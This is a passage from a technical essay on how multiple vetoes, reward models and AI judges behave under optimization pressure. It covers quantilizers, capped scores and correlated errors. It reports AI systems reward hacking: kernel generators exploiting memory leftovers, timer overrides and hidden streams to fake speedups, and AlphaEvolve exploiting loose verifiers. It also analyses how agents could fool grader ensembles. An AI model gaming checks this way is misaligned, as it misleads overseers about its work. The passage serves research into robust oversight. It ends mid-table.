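Now add the second veto from the best-of-n example, which one bad output in 1,000 fools. If the two vetoes err independently, the base distribution contains only one output that fools both for every million genuine ones. But such an output outscores genuine ones on both vetoes. If each veto carries the full exponent, the ratio becomes

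$$\frac{10^{-7} \times 0.999^{2w}}{0.1 \times 0.9^{2w}} = 10^{-6} \times 1.11^{2w} = \left(0.001 \times 1.11^{w}\right)^2.$$

This is the square of the ratio for one veto, so it also reaches one to one at an exponent of about 66. Squaring shrinks a ratio below one and enlarges a ratio above one, so the second veto cuts the share of fooling outputs from 16% to 3% at an exponent of 50 but raises it from 81% to 95% at 80. Ten independent vetoes of this kind would also cross over at about 66, but more abruptly, with fooling outputs rising from 0.2% of the samples at an exponent of 60 to 99.8% at 72.

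If half of the outputs that fool the first veto also fool the second, these shared failures are half as common as the first veto's failures but get the score advantage twice. The ratio is $0.0005 \times 1.11^{2w}$, which reaches one to one when $w$ is about 36. The second veto helps only at exponents below about 7, where fooling outputs made up at most 0.2% of samples with the first veto alone.

The designer could instead split the exponent, giving each veto $w/2$. The table gives the total exponent at which fooling outputs reach half of the samples, except in the middle column, which gives the exponent on each veto. With one veto, the exponent is 66.

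| Failures in common | Each veto at full exponent | Exponent divided between the vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 66 | 132 |
| Half | 36 | 73 |
| All | 33 | 66 |

When the exponent is divided between the two vetoes, adding the second helps unless they share all their failures. The harm in the middle column therefore comes from the extra pressure, not from the veto itself. Doubling the exponent on a single veto would also lower its crossover point to 33. A designer who finds an exponent that works for one veto and then gives a second veto the same exponent doubles the pressure, perhaps unintentionally. However, dividing the exponent makes each veto less effective at suppressing the outputs it scores low.

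Dividing the exponent only postpones the crossover, and making fooling outputs rarer postpones it less than we might expect. Suppose the outputs that fool a single veto use ten tricks equally often, and the designer patches the tricks one at a time. The first patch moves the crossover from 66 to 67, and nine patches move it to 88. In a best-of-n search with 10,000 draws, the first patch reduces the chance that a fooling output wins from 63% to 59%, and nine patches reduce it to about 10%. Patching tricks one at a time therefore helps much more against a limited number of draws than against a large exponent.

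These figures depend on assumptions that favour the sceptical view. The shared failures score 0.999 on both vetoes. If they scored only 0.9 on the second, a veto at full exponent would give them no extra advantage, and the crossover when half the failures are shared would be 73 instead of 36. If they scored 0.8 on the second, more pressure would remove them.

The example also assumes that every genuine output scores 0.9. If one genuine output in 100 instead scored 0.999 on both vetoes, these outputs would outnumber the half-shared failures by 20 to 1 at any exponent, and fooling outputs could never exceed about 5% of the samples. Strong pressure is harmful only if bad outputs dominate the very top of the combined score. Adversarial tests of combined defences can measure how many failures real vetoes share.

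### Kernels rewarded for speed

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs an operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, language models receive 250 tasks written in ordinary code and try to write faster kernels for them. A kernel's speed counts only if its output matches the original code's. Correctness is therefore a yes-or-no veto, and speed is a graded score with no fixed maximum.

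In February 2025 Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search and reportedly made code 10 to 100 times faster. Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had avoided the correctness check. The news report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's correction, which acknowledged "a memory exploit in the evaluation code".

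KernelBench had a flaw of this sort. According to *Kevin* (2025), the benchmark ran the original code just before the kernel under test, so the kernel could be given memory that still held the right answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass. *Kevin*, which trained a model to write kernels, fixed this by running the kernel under test before the original code.

Other exploits targeted the timing measurement. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a model discovered during reinforcement learning that it could distort this measurement by creating extra streams, which are separate queues of work on the processor. The reported speedup was 18 times, although the computation was no faster. According to the paper, such exploits often take careful human inspection to detect.

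In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana later measured how much exploitable tasks had inflated results. Their new system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels that exploited flaws in the tasks had passed the correctness check with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

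They then built a benchmark that varies the starting values and input sizes and estimates running time in several ways. The search still produced some specialized kernels. It measured speed on only one input size, and its kernels for two simple operations lost performance on other sizes, though a kernel for a more complex operation kept its advantage. This is less serious than a wrong answer but has the same cause, since the search optimized measured speed and the designers wanted speed in general.

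By March 2026, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) was combining checks on running kernels with a language model that inspected their code. These flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| Computing at lower numerical precision, then converting the result back | 6.4% |
| Overriding the functions that measure time | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on extra streams | 2.5% |
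| Storing correct answers and replaying them during timing | 1.6% |

The trick with extra streams was still in use eight months after *CUDA-L1* described it. The most common exploit relied on the correctness check's tolerance for small numerical differences. Three months later, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collected 15 publicly reported strategies for exploiting KernelBench, 11 of which targeted the checking or timing of kernels instead of the task itself.

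Newer benchmarks include defences from the start. *CANN Bench* (2026) makes them part of its specification and checks that the submitted kernel did the work being timed. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) argues that testing a kernel in isolation cannot fully capture how it behaves in use, so it runs each kernel inside a complete software framework. Its timer covers work by any thread, stream or process.

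This history fits both the view that patches move exploits and the earlier account of where search effort goes. A kernel can't raise its score by being more than correct, but a false 18x speedup scores far higher than a real 1.5x speedup. Once the correctness check is hard to exploit, the timing measurement is the obvious next target.

But the history is not a controlled test, because different teams used different models and benchmarks, and several of the exploits may have coexisted before anyone looked for them. The patches also did some good. A 49% speedup remained after Lange and colleagues excluded the flawed tasks, and about 85% of the submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* were not flagged, although some may contain undetected exploits.

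### Loose verifiers in mathematics

Exploits also occur in mathematical search, even though the true constraint has an exact definition. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and an evaluator scores the results to select which programs to develop further. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. One source of flaws was a verifier that checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, a function that must never be negative could dip below zero between those points.

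In one problem, the score depended on integrals that the evaluator approximated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the approximation and got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues said that if they tried the problem again, they would restrict the search to bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, which had worked well on similar problems. A computer can calculate the relevant integrals of these step functions almost exactly, so there is little error left to exploit. The researchers did not suggest adding a test for irregular functions.

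A surprising score can also be real. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made an inequality about polynomials true, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm this by ruling out the rest. It could not rule out some of those pairs. They then realized they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions, that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. A veto based on their original belief would have rejected a correct result.

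For some problems they made the verifier itself stricter. A fast version used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers and so can accept wrong answers. A slower, more reliable version used exact fractions.

Another problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Rounding often makes it impossible to confirm that the overlap is exactly zero, so the evaluator measured the total overlap. If it was below about $10^{-20}$, Georgiev and colleagues could prove that a slightly adjusted arrangement had no overlap, so exploiting the verifier's tolerance would gain nothing.

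## The case for changing the veto or the search

Georgiev and colleagues repaired AlphaEvolve's setup mostly without adding tests. A third view of products is that repairs like these, to the search and the existing verifier, matter most. On this view, designers should limit how strongly the search optimizes against the vetoes, or change the reward for doing so, rather than adjust the number of vetoes.

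### Aiming at the grade

Some alignment researchers object to any AI agent whose goal is to find plans that a grader scores highly. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. A plan that produces many diamonds scores well, but so does a plan that makes the grader overestimate the number. An agent that selects plans only by their score has no basis for preferring the first kind. If it can search through enough plans, the one with the highest score will probably be of the second kind.

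They illustrate the point with two schoolchildren. One wants to work hard, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. The children behave alike until the second notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that keeps him near the gym. He then spends more time there and less on his work. As he gets smarter, he finds more of these errors. The first child may make mistakes too, but he gains nothing by looking for them.

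One proposed remedy is to use a large, diverse ensemble of graders, trained from different starting points or on different information. The agent would look for plans with a high average score and little disagreement among the graders. The commenter who suggested this expected larger and more varied ensembles to work better, but suspected that a superintelligence could still exploit them. The critics of grading replied that the system would still work against itself, with one part trying to trick the graders and each grader trying not to be tricked. A plan that fools every grader equally would get a high average score with no disagreement, so it would meet the ensemble's criteria perfectly. Adding graders makes such plans rarer but doesn't stop the agent from searching for them.

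Other researchers think this is too pessimistic. A grader can have errors as long as this particular agent cannot find and exploit them, so the gap between a good grader and the intended goal may be small enough to ignore. The grader could also examine the reasoning that produced a plan, which would make it harder to trick. Trying to give the agent the right goal directly can fail in a similar way. If trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent, it may learn to pursue pictures of diamonds.

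A further objection is that any planner must evaluate plans somehow. The critics accept this, but distinguish between comparing about three sensible plans and searching all possible plans for the highest rating, which is the same as the distinction between best-of-3 search with a good base distribution and unrestricted gradient search. On this view, the safety of planning depends on where the plans come from and how many the planner considers. The objectors point out that people mostly compare a few sensible plans and still talk themselves into disastrous ideas fairly often.

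The dispute is partly about what future agents will want. Analyzing a gradient search on a veto's score doesn't require speculating about that, because the search only raises the score.

### Incentive and ability

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR AI, treats the problem as a matter of degree. It considers "helper" models that train or check a main system, as a veto does. A helper's risk of exploitation depends on how strongly the main system is optimized against it and on how able that system is to find an exploit. The paper gives these subjective ratings:

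| Role of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Model that supports imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tool for auditing the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The same network could therefore be fairly safe as an auditor and unsafe as a training target. Even an auditor comes under some pressure if developers adjust the training and try again whenever the audit fails. The paper compares this to researchers who overfit to a test set.

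Making the helper harder to fool would also solve the problem, but the paper argues that this probably won't be achieved in time. Its main evidence comes from Go. FAR AI's researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games. A later adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than the 2,048 at which it is already strongly superhuman. The paper estimated a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world. In image generation, the adversarially trained classifier described earlier was only modestly better than an ordinary one.

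The paper recommends using several independent helpers of different kinds, since a single unexploited helper can still give a warning. But it adds that inputs that fool one model often fool others, and that the main system could combine attacks on several. It presents reducing the optimization pressure as more promising. Developers can keep a helper out of training if its output isn't needed there. If it is needed, they can start from a model that imitates people and add only a limited amount of optimization. They can also return the main system to an earlier checkpoint after the helper has learned from an exploit, so that the helper only has to avoid falling for the same attack repeatedly.

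Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a theoretical case for limiting the search. Under their conditions, an agent capable enough to maximize a fixed proxy for good outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large number of bits of information about what the designer wants. Adding vetoes is one way to supply more bits, but on this account, making the proxy safe would take far more effort than the designer could give. Random behaviour is harmless under the same conditions, and they prove that limiting the agent's capability to the right level between these extremes avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

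The theorem concerns agents that can find the best policy in a complex environment. A chemist can't use it to work out how many vetoes a molecule generator needs or how much capability is appropriate.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed limiting a search with a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and draws at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.1$, it draws from the best-scoring tenth without favouring the highest scores within it. With $q = 1$, it samples the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a search for the highest score the base distribution can produce.

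Let $T$ be the set of outputs in the top fraction. Ignoring ties at the boundary, the base distribution gives $T$ a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer must divide by $q$ to make its own probabilities add up to one:

$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{base}}(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in } T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For any set $U$ of bad outputs, it follows that

$$Q(U) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(U \cap T)}{q} \le \frac{p_{\text{base}}(U)}{q}.$$

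A 0.1-quantilizer therefore makes any bad outcome at most 10 times as probable as it was, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The expected harm from bad outcomes grows by at most the same factors. The proof requires no assumptions about the score, so the bound holds even if every bad output gets past every veto.

Quantilizers also get the highest expected score of any procedure that satisfies this limit for every possible cost. Under this limit, no output can have a probability above $p_{\text{base}}(x)/q$, so the best strategy is to give the top-scoring outputs that maximum until the probabilities sum to 1.

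In the earlier scored example, a tenth of outputs are genuine, and one in 10,000 fools the veto and outscores them. A quantilizer would produce:

| $q$ | Genuine | Fooling | Other bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Fooling outputs all score at the very top, so their share equals the bound in every row. The best setting is about 0.1, the share of outputs that deserve to pass. Best-of-10 has the same worst-case limit, but only 65% of its winners are genuine. A quantilizer does better because it never accepts an output from below the cutoff.

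Khalaf and colleagues keep the usual procedures and tune their strength instead. They recommend stopping at the hacking threshold, about 70 draws in this example. They also propose choosing the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution, a method that closely approximates sampling with an exponent. But a designer needs some measurement of true quality to find the threshold, which the quantilizer's bound does not require.

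The bound needs a base distribution in which bad outcomes are rare. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the designer's true reward into the proxy and a hidden part that the proxy omits. If human demonstrations lose at most $k$ on average from the hidden part, and that part is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$ from it. If the hidden part can be positive without limit, there is no guarantee. For example, half of the demonstrations could gain 100 from it and the other half lose 100, for an average of zero, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might pick only the losing half.

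Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Two successive choices with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as probable, and ten can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as probable. Filtering a text word by word therefore gives a much weaker guarantee than applying the same $q$ once to the finished text.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In one game, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but the proxy measured only how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned over and fell. Limiting the search with quantilizers earned more true reward than maximizing the proxy in all three games. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in the robot game, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat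 worse in the other two.

### The same bound for yes-or-no vetoes

Rejection sampling with yes-or-no vetoes has a matching bound. If $A$ is the set of outputs that pass every veto and $\rho$ is its share of the base distribution, then

$$P(U \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(U \cap A)}{\rho} \le \frac{p_{\text{base}}(U)}{\rho}.$$

However many vetoes there are, filtering multiplies the probability of a bad output by at most one over the share of outputs accepted. Suppose that one molecule in a million is a poison that none of the designer's vetoes detects. If the vetoes together accept 10% of molecules, one accepted molecule in 100,000 is this poison. If further vetoes cut the accepted share to 0.1% and also miss the poison, one accepted molecule in 1,000 is this poison. The further vetoes may have removed many other bad molecules, but they have made the poison that every veto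 misses 100 times as common among accepted molecules.

An exponent has the same effect less visibly. When scores cannot exceed one, sampling with an exponent of $w$ is the same as accepting each draw with probability $v(x)^w$. In the scored example, an exponent of 66 accepts only about one draw in 5,300, although a tenth of all draws are genuine. Because genuine outputs score 0.9 instead of 1, only about one in 1,000 of them is accepted, so fooling outputs become as common as genuine ones among the accepted draws. Gradient search has no bound of this kind, since it does not choose among draws from the base distribution.

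The guarantee requires many draws when good outputs are rare. If the designer wants at least half of the accepted outputs to be good, the share of outputs that the vetoes accept can be at most twice the share of good outputs in the base distribution. If one output in a million is good, the vetoes can accept at most two in a million. At that rate, the designer needs about 500,000 draws per accepted output, and a disaster that occurs once in a billion draws from the base distribution could account for one in 2,000 accepted outputs.

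*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, makes a similar point about a language model that imitates a good person. Such a model is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because a person is unlikely to do either. A filter strict enough to find the solution also weakens the protection against a takeover. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model roughly to the extent that it is more powerful. A quantilizer also needs a lot of computation, since keeping the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws.

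A reply to the post argues that quantilizers should be compared with systems that do not start from a generative model. Quantilizers are safer than such systems if the base distribution is safe and the task does not need a strict filter. This suggests improving the generator first, so that good outputs are common and mild filtering is enough. The post gives the example of prompting the model to write as an extremely capable person, but warns that capable people can also do more harm.

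### Capping the score

The designer can also change the veto so that high scores stop mattering once an output passes. A capped veto replaces $v(x)$ with $\min(v(x), c)$, where $c$ is the pass mark. In the scored example with a cap of 0.9, fooling outputs lose their advantage, and the ratio of fooling to genuine outputs becomes

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9^{w}}{0.1 \times 0.9^{w}} = 0.001.$$

With the cap, fooling outputs stay at about 0.1% of samples at any exponent, instead of coming to dominate as the exponent rises. The cap also works for best-of-n search if the search breaks ties at random. With 10,000 draws, it lowers the chance that a fooling output wins from 63% to 0.1%.

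The exponent still acts on outputs that score below the cap. Suppose that another 20% of the base distribution is bad and scores 0.5. At an exponent of 10, a cap of 0.9 leaves about one of these for every 180 genuine outputs, while a cap of 0.5 would leave two for every genuine output. A cap that is too high fails more gradually. At 0.95, fooling outputs still reach half of the samples, but at an exponent of 128 instead of 66.

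The designer therefore has to know roughly where good outputs score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reports that this isn't difficult in practice for a given reward model. With one harmlessness reward model, over 90% of responses scoring at least −12 were judged harmless, so the paper argues that raising scores further is often unnecessary. Its method maximizes a main reward and requires secondary ones, such as harmlessness, only to pass a threshold.

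A smoother version converts each reward $r_i$ to $\log \sigma(r_i)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and adds the results. The sum is the logarithm of a product of factors that cannot exceed one, so a very high rating on one reward cannot make up for a low rating on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that this sum did better than a sum of the raw rewards in best-of-n search and after light reinforcement learning, apparently because it required outputs to do well on both rewards. After heavier training, the raw sum led to reward hacking and the transformed sum did much better.

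Pass-or-fail scores may be worth using even when the reward model makes no errors. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked which reward between 0 and a maximum $B$ would serve a user best when the base distribution stays in the product. They proved that the best one gives $B$ to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With those values as rewards and an exponent of 1, the neutral answer comes up 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise this to 69%.

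The maximum reward $B$ also limits how far the result can drift from the base distribution. A reward between 0 and $B$ multiplies each output's probability by a factor between 1 and $e^{wB}$ before rescaling, so no output can become more than $e^{wB}$ times as probable. With $B = 3$ and an exponent $w = 1$, the limit is about 20, the same as for a quantilizer that draws from the top twentieth. However, the theorem about the best reward assumes that the designer can compute the user's true preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues also found the strict threshold too restrictive in practice and relaxed it.

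A different change to the veto lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty that is meant to be small for the language model's typical responses and large for atypical ones. If the penalty is always at least as large as the reward model's overestimate, the corrected score never exceeds the true one, and best-of-n search cannot exploit the error. But the penalty comes from another learned model, which has to recognize the outputs that the reward model gets wrong and would miss a fooling output that looks typical.

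### Where a cap does not help

A cap removes the reward for exceeding the pass mark, but it does not exclude outputs that pass wrongly. The search will find these outputs if another factor in the product favours them. Suppose the designer of the molecule generator also wants strong binding to a target and leaves that factor uncapped. If the molecules that fool the capped liver network score twice as high for binding as genuine ones, the ratio of fooling to genuine outputs is $0.001 \times 2^{w}$, and the two kinds are equally common when the exponent $w$ is about 10. The GPU kernels failed this way when the uncapped reward for speed led the search to exploit gaps in a yes-or-no correctness check.

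Capping every factor would remove this pressure. The product would be the same for all outputs that pass every factor, so the base distribution would determine the choice among them, with the filtering bound as the guarantee. That suits a designer who needs an acceptable molecule, but one who needs the strongest binder or the fastest kernel has to leave at least one score uncapped, and also loses information wherever a cap removes the difference between good and excellent outputs.

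A cap also doesn't control how a gradient search reaches the pass mark. A search that starts from a failing output climbs until the output passes the veto. If the nearest passing output is one that fools the veto, the search will probably stop there, whether or not the score would have kept rising beyond it.

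## Whether different vetoes fail on the same outputs

The three views of products differ first on how often an output that wrongly passes one veto also wrongly passes another. Researchers have measured this with image classifiers, reward models and language model judges.

### Why separately trained models share failures

Suppose two teams separately train liver networks on published laboratory results, and no laboratory has tested molecules with a certain rare ring structure. If the ring is toxic, neither network could have learned this from its training data, so both may pass molecules that contain it.

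Networks can also learn the same shortcut. If most of the toxic molecules in the data are large, any network trained on that data can reduce its errors by treating size as a sign of danger. Both networks will then overrate small toxic molecules. A different architecture or random starting point doesn't remove the shortcut, because the pattern is in the data.

Different vetoes can also fail on the same outputs for reasons that are harder to explain. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools another that the attacker never used, which researchers call transfer. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, cite earlier work in which attacks transferred even between neural networks and older kinds of classifier.

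They also found that gradient similarity predicts transfer well. They protected a small digit classifier with noise-removing networks at three points, built attack images against this version, and tried the images on six versions with only one or two of the protections. One version's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the attacked version's (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), and 96% of the images from the most successful attack fooled it too. For a version with a similarity of 0.19, the figure was 0.2%. Across the six versions, the correlation between similarity and transfer was at least 0.99 for every attack.

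Adam and colleagues then trained pairs of small classifiers to have either parallel or perpendicular gradients. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs, so designers can train vetoes to fail more independently.

However, this protects less against a search that follows both gradients. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two vetoes' log scores, a small step of $\eta(g_1+g_2)$ changes the first log score by about

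$$\eta\left(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + g_1\cdot g_2\right).$$

When the gradients are at right angles, the last term is zero and both scores still rise. With $m$ vetoes whose gradients are equally large and at right angles, raising every log score by a given amount takes a step $\sqrt{m}$ times as long as raising just one, or 41% longer for two vetoes and 73% longer for three. The search has to lower one veto's score to raise another's only if their gradients point in opposing directions.

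### Attacks on combined defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences make a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked:

- Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours in an image, separately smooths it, and flags the image if the classifier's answers for the different versions disagree too much. Its designers chose these methods to complement each other. Reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few.
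- An ensemble of specialists adds classifiers trained on subsets of the classes to one general classifier, and has full confidence in a label only if all the relevant classifiers agree.
- The last combination joins three detectors from separate research groups and rejects an image if any of them flags it, so it is a product of yes-or-no vetoes.

The table gives the average distortion the attacks needed, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values:

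| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

Defeating feature squeezing on digits required 23% more distortion than defeating its stronger part, colour reduction, alone. It appeared to require less on photographs, an odd result that the attack method probably explains. Colour reduction hides the gradient, so He and colleagues restarted their search from many random points and kept the smallest successful change they found. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on the distortion an attacker needs.

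The three detectors together raised the required distortion by about 60% over an undefended classifier. He et al. say that fooling all three took only slightly more distortion than fooling the strongest one.

They then built images to fool one detector at a time and tested them on the others. One detector examines the image, another examines the classifier's inner layers, and the last estimates how typical the classifier's final hidden layer activity is.

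| Images built to fool | Also fool the image detector | Also fool the inner-layer detector | Also fool the typicality detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Typicality detector | 21% | 18% | – |

The typicality detector adds almost nothing to either of the other detectors, but each of them stops about four in five of the images built to fool the typicality detector. A single figure for how much two vetoes overlap would hide this difference.

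He and colleagues suggest that transfer explains why the combination is weak. That can only be part of the explanation, because several of the rates are well below 100%. Their attack on the combination searched for shared failures directly, rather than depending on transfer, by working against whichever detector was flagging the image most strongly at the time. The modest extra distortion it needed is roughly what we would expect from the calculation for gradients at right angles.

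A later test found a larger benefit from combining detectors. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, trained four small detectors, each on attacks built with a different loss function. They averaged the detectors' outputs, using weights computed separately for each image. This is only indirect evidence about vetoes, because the method averages outputs instead of multiplying them. The test was strict, because it applied several attacks to each image and counted a success only if the defence caught them all.

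Granese and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a detector scores an attacked image as more suspicious than a natural one, so guessing gives 50%. On one set of attacks on small photographs, the combination scored 95.9% when the attacks targeted only the classifier and 36.5% when they also targeted all the detectors. After the detectors were retrained on attacks of this kind, the combination reached 54.6%, slightly better than guessing, compared with 36.2% for the best single detector. When tuned to catch 95% of the attacks, the combination also flagged 73% of natural images, while each detector alone flagged at least 96%.

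### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023 two groups tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used Gao and colleagues' set-up, in which a large reward model stands in for human judgement. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the same data from different random starting points, and in some experiments made a quarter of the labels wrong. One of their methods scored each answer by the lowest of the five ratings, which gives every member something close to a veto. In best-of-n search, cautious scoring of this kind almost eliminated the fall in true score under heavy optimization pressure and improved performance by up to 70%.

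This set-up favors ensembles because the wrong labels were random. People who rate answers also have consistent biases, and every reward model trained on their ratings can learn those biases.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, found errors that every member of a reward model ensemble shared. In some ensembles, the members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed of their final training. In others, each member started from a separately pretrained model. Both kinds withstood optimization better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more, but neither removed the shared errors. For example, when the reward was for helpfulness, optimized models turned more of their answers into lists because every member overrated that format.

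### How often language models make the same mistakes

Designers now often use a language model as a veto by asking it to judge whether an answer is correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures.

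Some of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models with nothing in common will still choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this with

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{exp}}}{1 - A_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $A$ is how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one is wrong. $A_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected if the two erred independently, given how often each is wrong and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. When $\kappa$ is zero, the two models fail together no more often than they would by chance.

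One study compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. It measured how differently two models write by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their texts together, since shared patterns save space. Average $\kappa$ was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that differed most. Differences in the texts' meaning had almost no effect by themselves. The link with writing patterns is modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance would produce.

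In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a related measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

They also found that judges overrate models that resemble them. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A veto can therefore share failures with the generator it checks. If it does, some of the generator's ordinary mistakes will get past the veto without any search for them.

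### Panels of judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}$$

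independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Unlike a majority vote, a unanimity rule gives each judge a veto. In Kohli's data, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9% of these verdicts were wrong, whereas single judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of all items. Requiring unanimity therefore made errors much rarer, but the reduction would have been far larger with independent judges, who would almost never be unanimous and wrong. It also left 681 items without a verdict.

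The same distinction applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It concludes that consensus does not help, because a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a rule that accepted only unanimous answers could have accepted a wrong one on at most 1.6%. However, that rule would have rejected a correct answer whenever even one model erred.

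In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well recent judges pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different developers did not lower the correlation, which was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between models from Google alone. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one.

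A low correlation alone does not make a judge a good second veto. The table uses the earlier formula for joint failures. It assumes that the first judge is right 92% of the time and that a verdict is accepted only if a second judge agrees. The small open-weight judges were right 66% of the time on average.

| Second judge | Repeats the first judge's errors | Keeps the first judge's correct verdicts | Accepted verdicts that are wrong |
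|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 8% |
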